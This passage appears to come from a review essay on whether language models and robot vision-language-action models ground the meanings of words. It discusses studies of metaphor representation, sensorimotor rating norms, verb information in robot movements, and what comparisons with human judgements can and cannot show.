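Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked for differences in how older Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models internally represent literal and metaphorical sentences. They gave a model pairs such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" and asked it to label each sentence literal or metaphorical. They then copied part of the model's internal activity from one sentence into the other. Copying the activity at the final full stop had a large effect, which suggests that the model stores information about the whole sentence there. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing a small part of that activity reversed the label in about 79%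 of new examples. Li and colleagues could also shift a model's explanation of an adjective from the physical sense towards the figurative one.

The experiment shows that these models distinguish the two uses and that the distinction affects their answers. But a word with two unrelated meanings could produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that the figurative sense of "warm" draws on knowledge of temperature. To test Lakoff's theory, researchers would have to change what the model represents about physical warmth and check whether its conclusions about warm welcomes also changed. Li and colleagues also prepared a set of verbs, the part of speech that matters most for action metaphors, but dropped it because the models did too poorly on it.

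Good performance on metaphors may be misleading. In many datasets, researchers replace a metaphor with its literal meaning and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a model may be able to match the two sentences by their shared words. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested interpretation across several datasets, tasks and prompts, partly to check for such biases. Its subtitle, "When Surface Features Matter More than Deep Understanding", summarizes its conclusion.

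Trott and Bergen's norms could provide a better test. They cover 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, including metaphorical pairs such as draining a pool and draining an account. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.45 to 0.75, depending on the scale, and were closer for the senses than for actions. Trott and Bergen did not test whether metaphors generally weaken a word's sensorimotor associations, in people or in GPT-4. GPT-4 is an old model, and Trott and Bergen expect newer ones to do better.

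Yang and colleagues' questions about shapes and positions come closest to testing image schemas such as containment. But a model that fails to rotate a figure correctly might still use containment to reason about categories, and a model that succeeds might not. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether spatial patterns support a model's abstract concepts.

### Robots that learn from acting

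Google introduced the term "vision-language-action model" with RT-2, which represented a robot's movements as text tokens and was trained on robot recordings and web data together. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), training data have since grown from tens of thousands of remotely controlled episodes to tens of thousands of hours of experience on many robots.

In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot's movements contain information about verbs that pictures lack. They used 27,271 recordings of a human-controlled robot arm, each with a written instruction containing one of 17 verbs. Programs predicted the verb from the arm's movements, from the first and last camera images, or from both. They measured the information in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

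The images added 0.282 bits of information to the movements, while the movements added only 0.059 bits to the images. Most of the extra information from movement concerned "move" and "put", actions that can leave a scene looking much the same. Movement added nothing for "fold", since a folded cloth is easy to recognise by sight. Kemmerer's theory of human verbs similarly implies that motor knowledge should matter most where sight can't distinguish two actions.

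Many robot models compress movements into a limited set of codes. Li and colleagues found that the usual methods discard some of the information about verbs, so they trained new codes that let a language model recover the written instruction. In simulated tasks, robots using these codes succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% for robots using similar codes trained only to reproduce the movement.

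This is good evidence that connecting language with movement makes a robot better at following instructions, but not that acting changed the meaning of verbs in the model. The language model stayed fixed while the codes developed, so words shaped the representation of movement and not the other way round.

Evidence is mixed on whether robot training preserves what a model learned from language. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) compared the robot model π0 with PaliGemma, the image-and-text model it was built from. A similar proportion of the patterns stored in each network had recognisable meanings, so robot training had not erased what the model knew from language. But the proportion could stay the same even if the representation of "grasp" changed. *VLA-Trace* (2026) cites findings that this kind of training can degrade a model's representations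 of language, and describes how it reshapes them as still unclear.

There appears to be no test of whether learning to act changes how a model uses verbs metaphorically. Such a test could use the *Figurative Archive* (2025), an open dataset that includes 60 Italian action metaphors with literal counterparts, half about the arms and half about the legs. Because most robot arms aren't attached to legs, the leg metaphors would be a natural control. If practice with a gripper changed how a model handled arm metaphors more than leg metaphors, experience of action might be influencing figurative meaning. Researchers would also have to show that the model drew better conclusions afterwards, because the training could simply have damaged it.

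### What a match or a mismatch can show

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains what comparing grounded and ungrounded models can establish. If the two represent concepts in the same way, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question under study. If they differ, data from people can show which is the better model of the human mind. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, likewise value language models as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. Both papers address which experiences are needed to produce human-like knowledge, which is a separate question from whether a particular model's words are grounded.

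A close match with people's ratings doesn't show that a language model has sensory experience. The ratings have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on some of them, and it has certainly been trained on a great deal of text by people who can see and move. Trott and Bergen report that GPT-4's ratings were sometimes closer to the human average than an individual person's were, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4 has more sensory experience than that person.

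Resemblance to the brain has the same limitation as evidence of grounding. Ningyu Xu, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* that models trained only to predict language develop concepts with a human-like structure. These concepts match people's judgements and align closely with patterns of brain activity. If such a match can arise without grounding, it doesn't show that a model is grounded. The result also weakens the argument that human-like concepts require a body, at least for the features these comparisons measure.

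A mismatch between a model's answers and people's doesn't prove that the model lacks grounding either. The same model can give answers close to people's or far from them depending on whether it rates words or lists properties, though its connection to the world is the same in both tasks. People with unusual bodies or senses would also differ from the average, although their words are as well grounded as anyone's. A robot that had learned "grasp" entirely through its own gripper would differ too, and its word would also be grounded. If a robot's ratings matched ours perfectly, it would more likely have learned them from human text than through its gripper.
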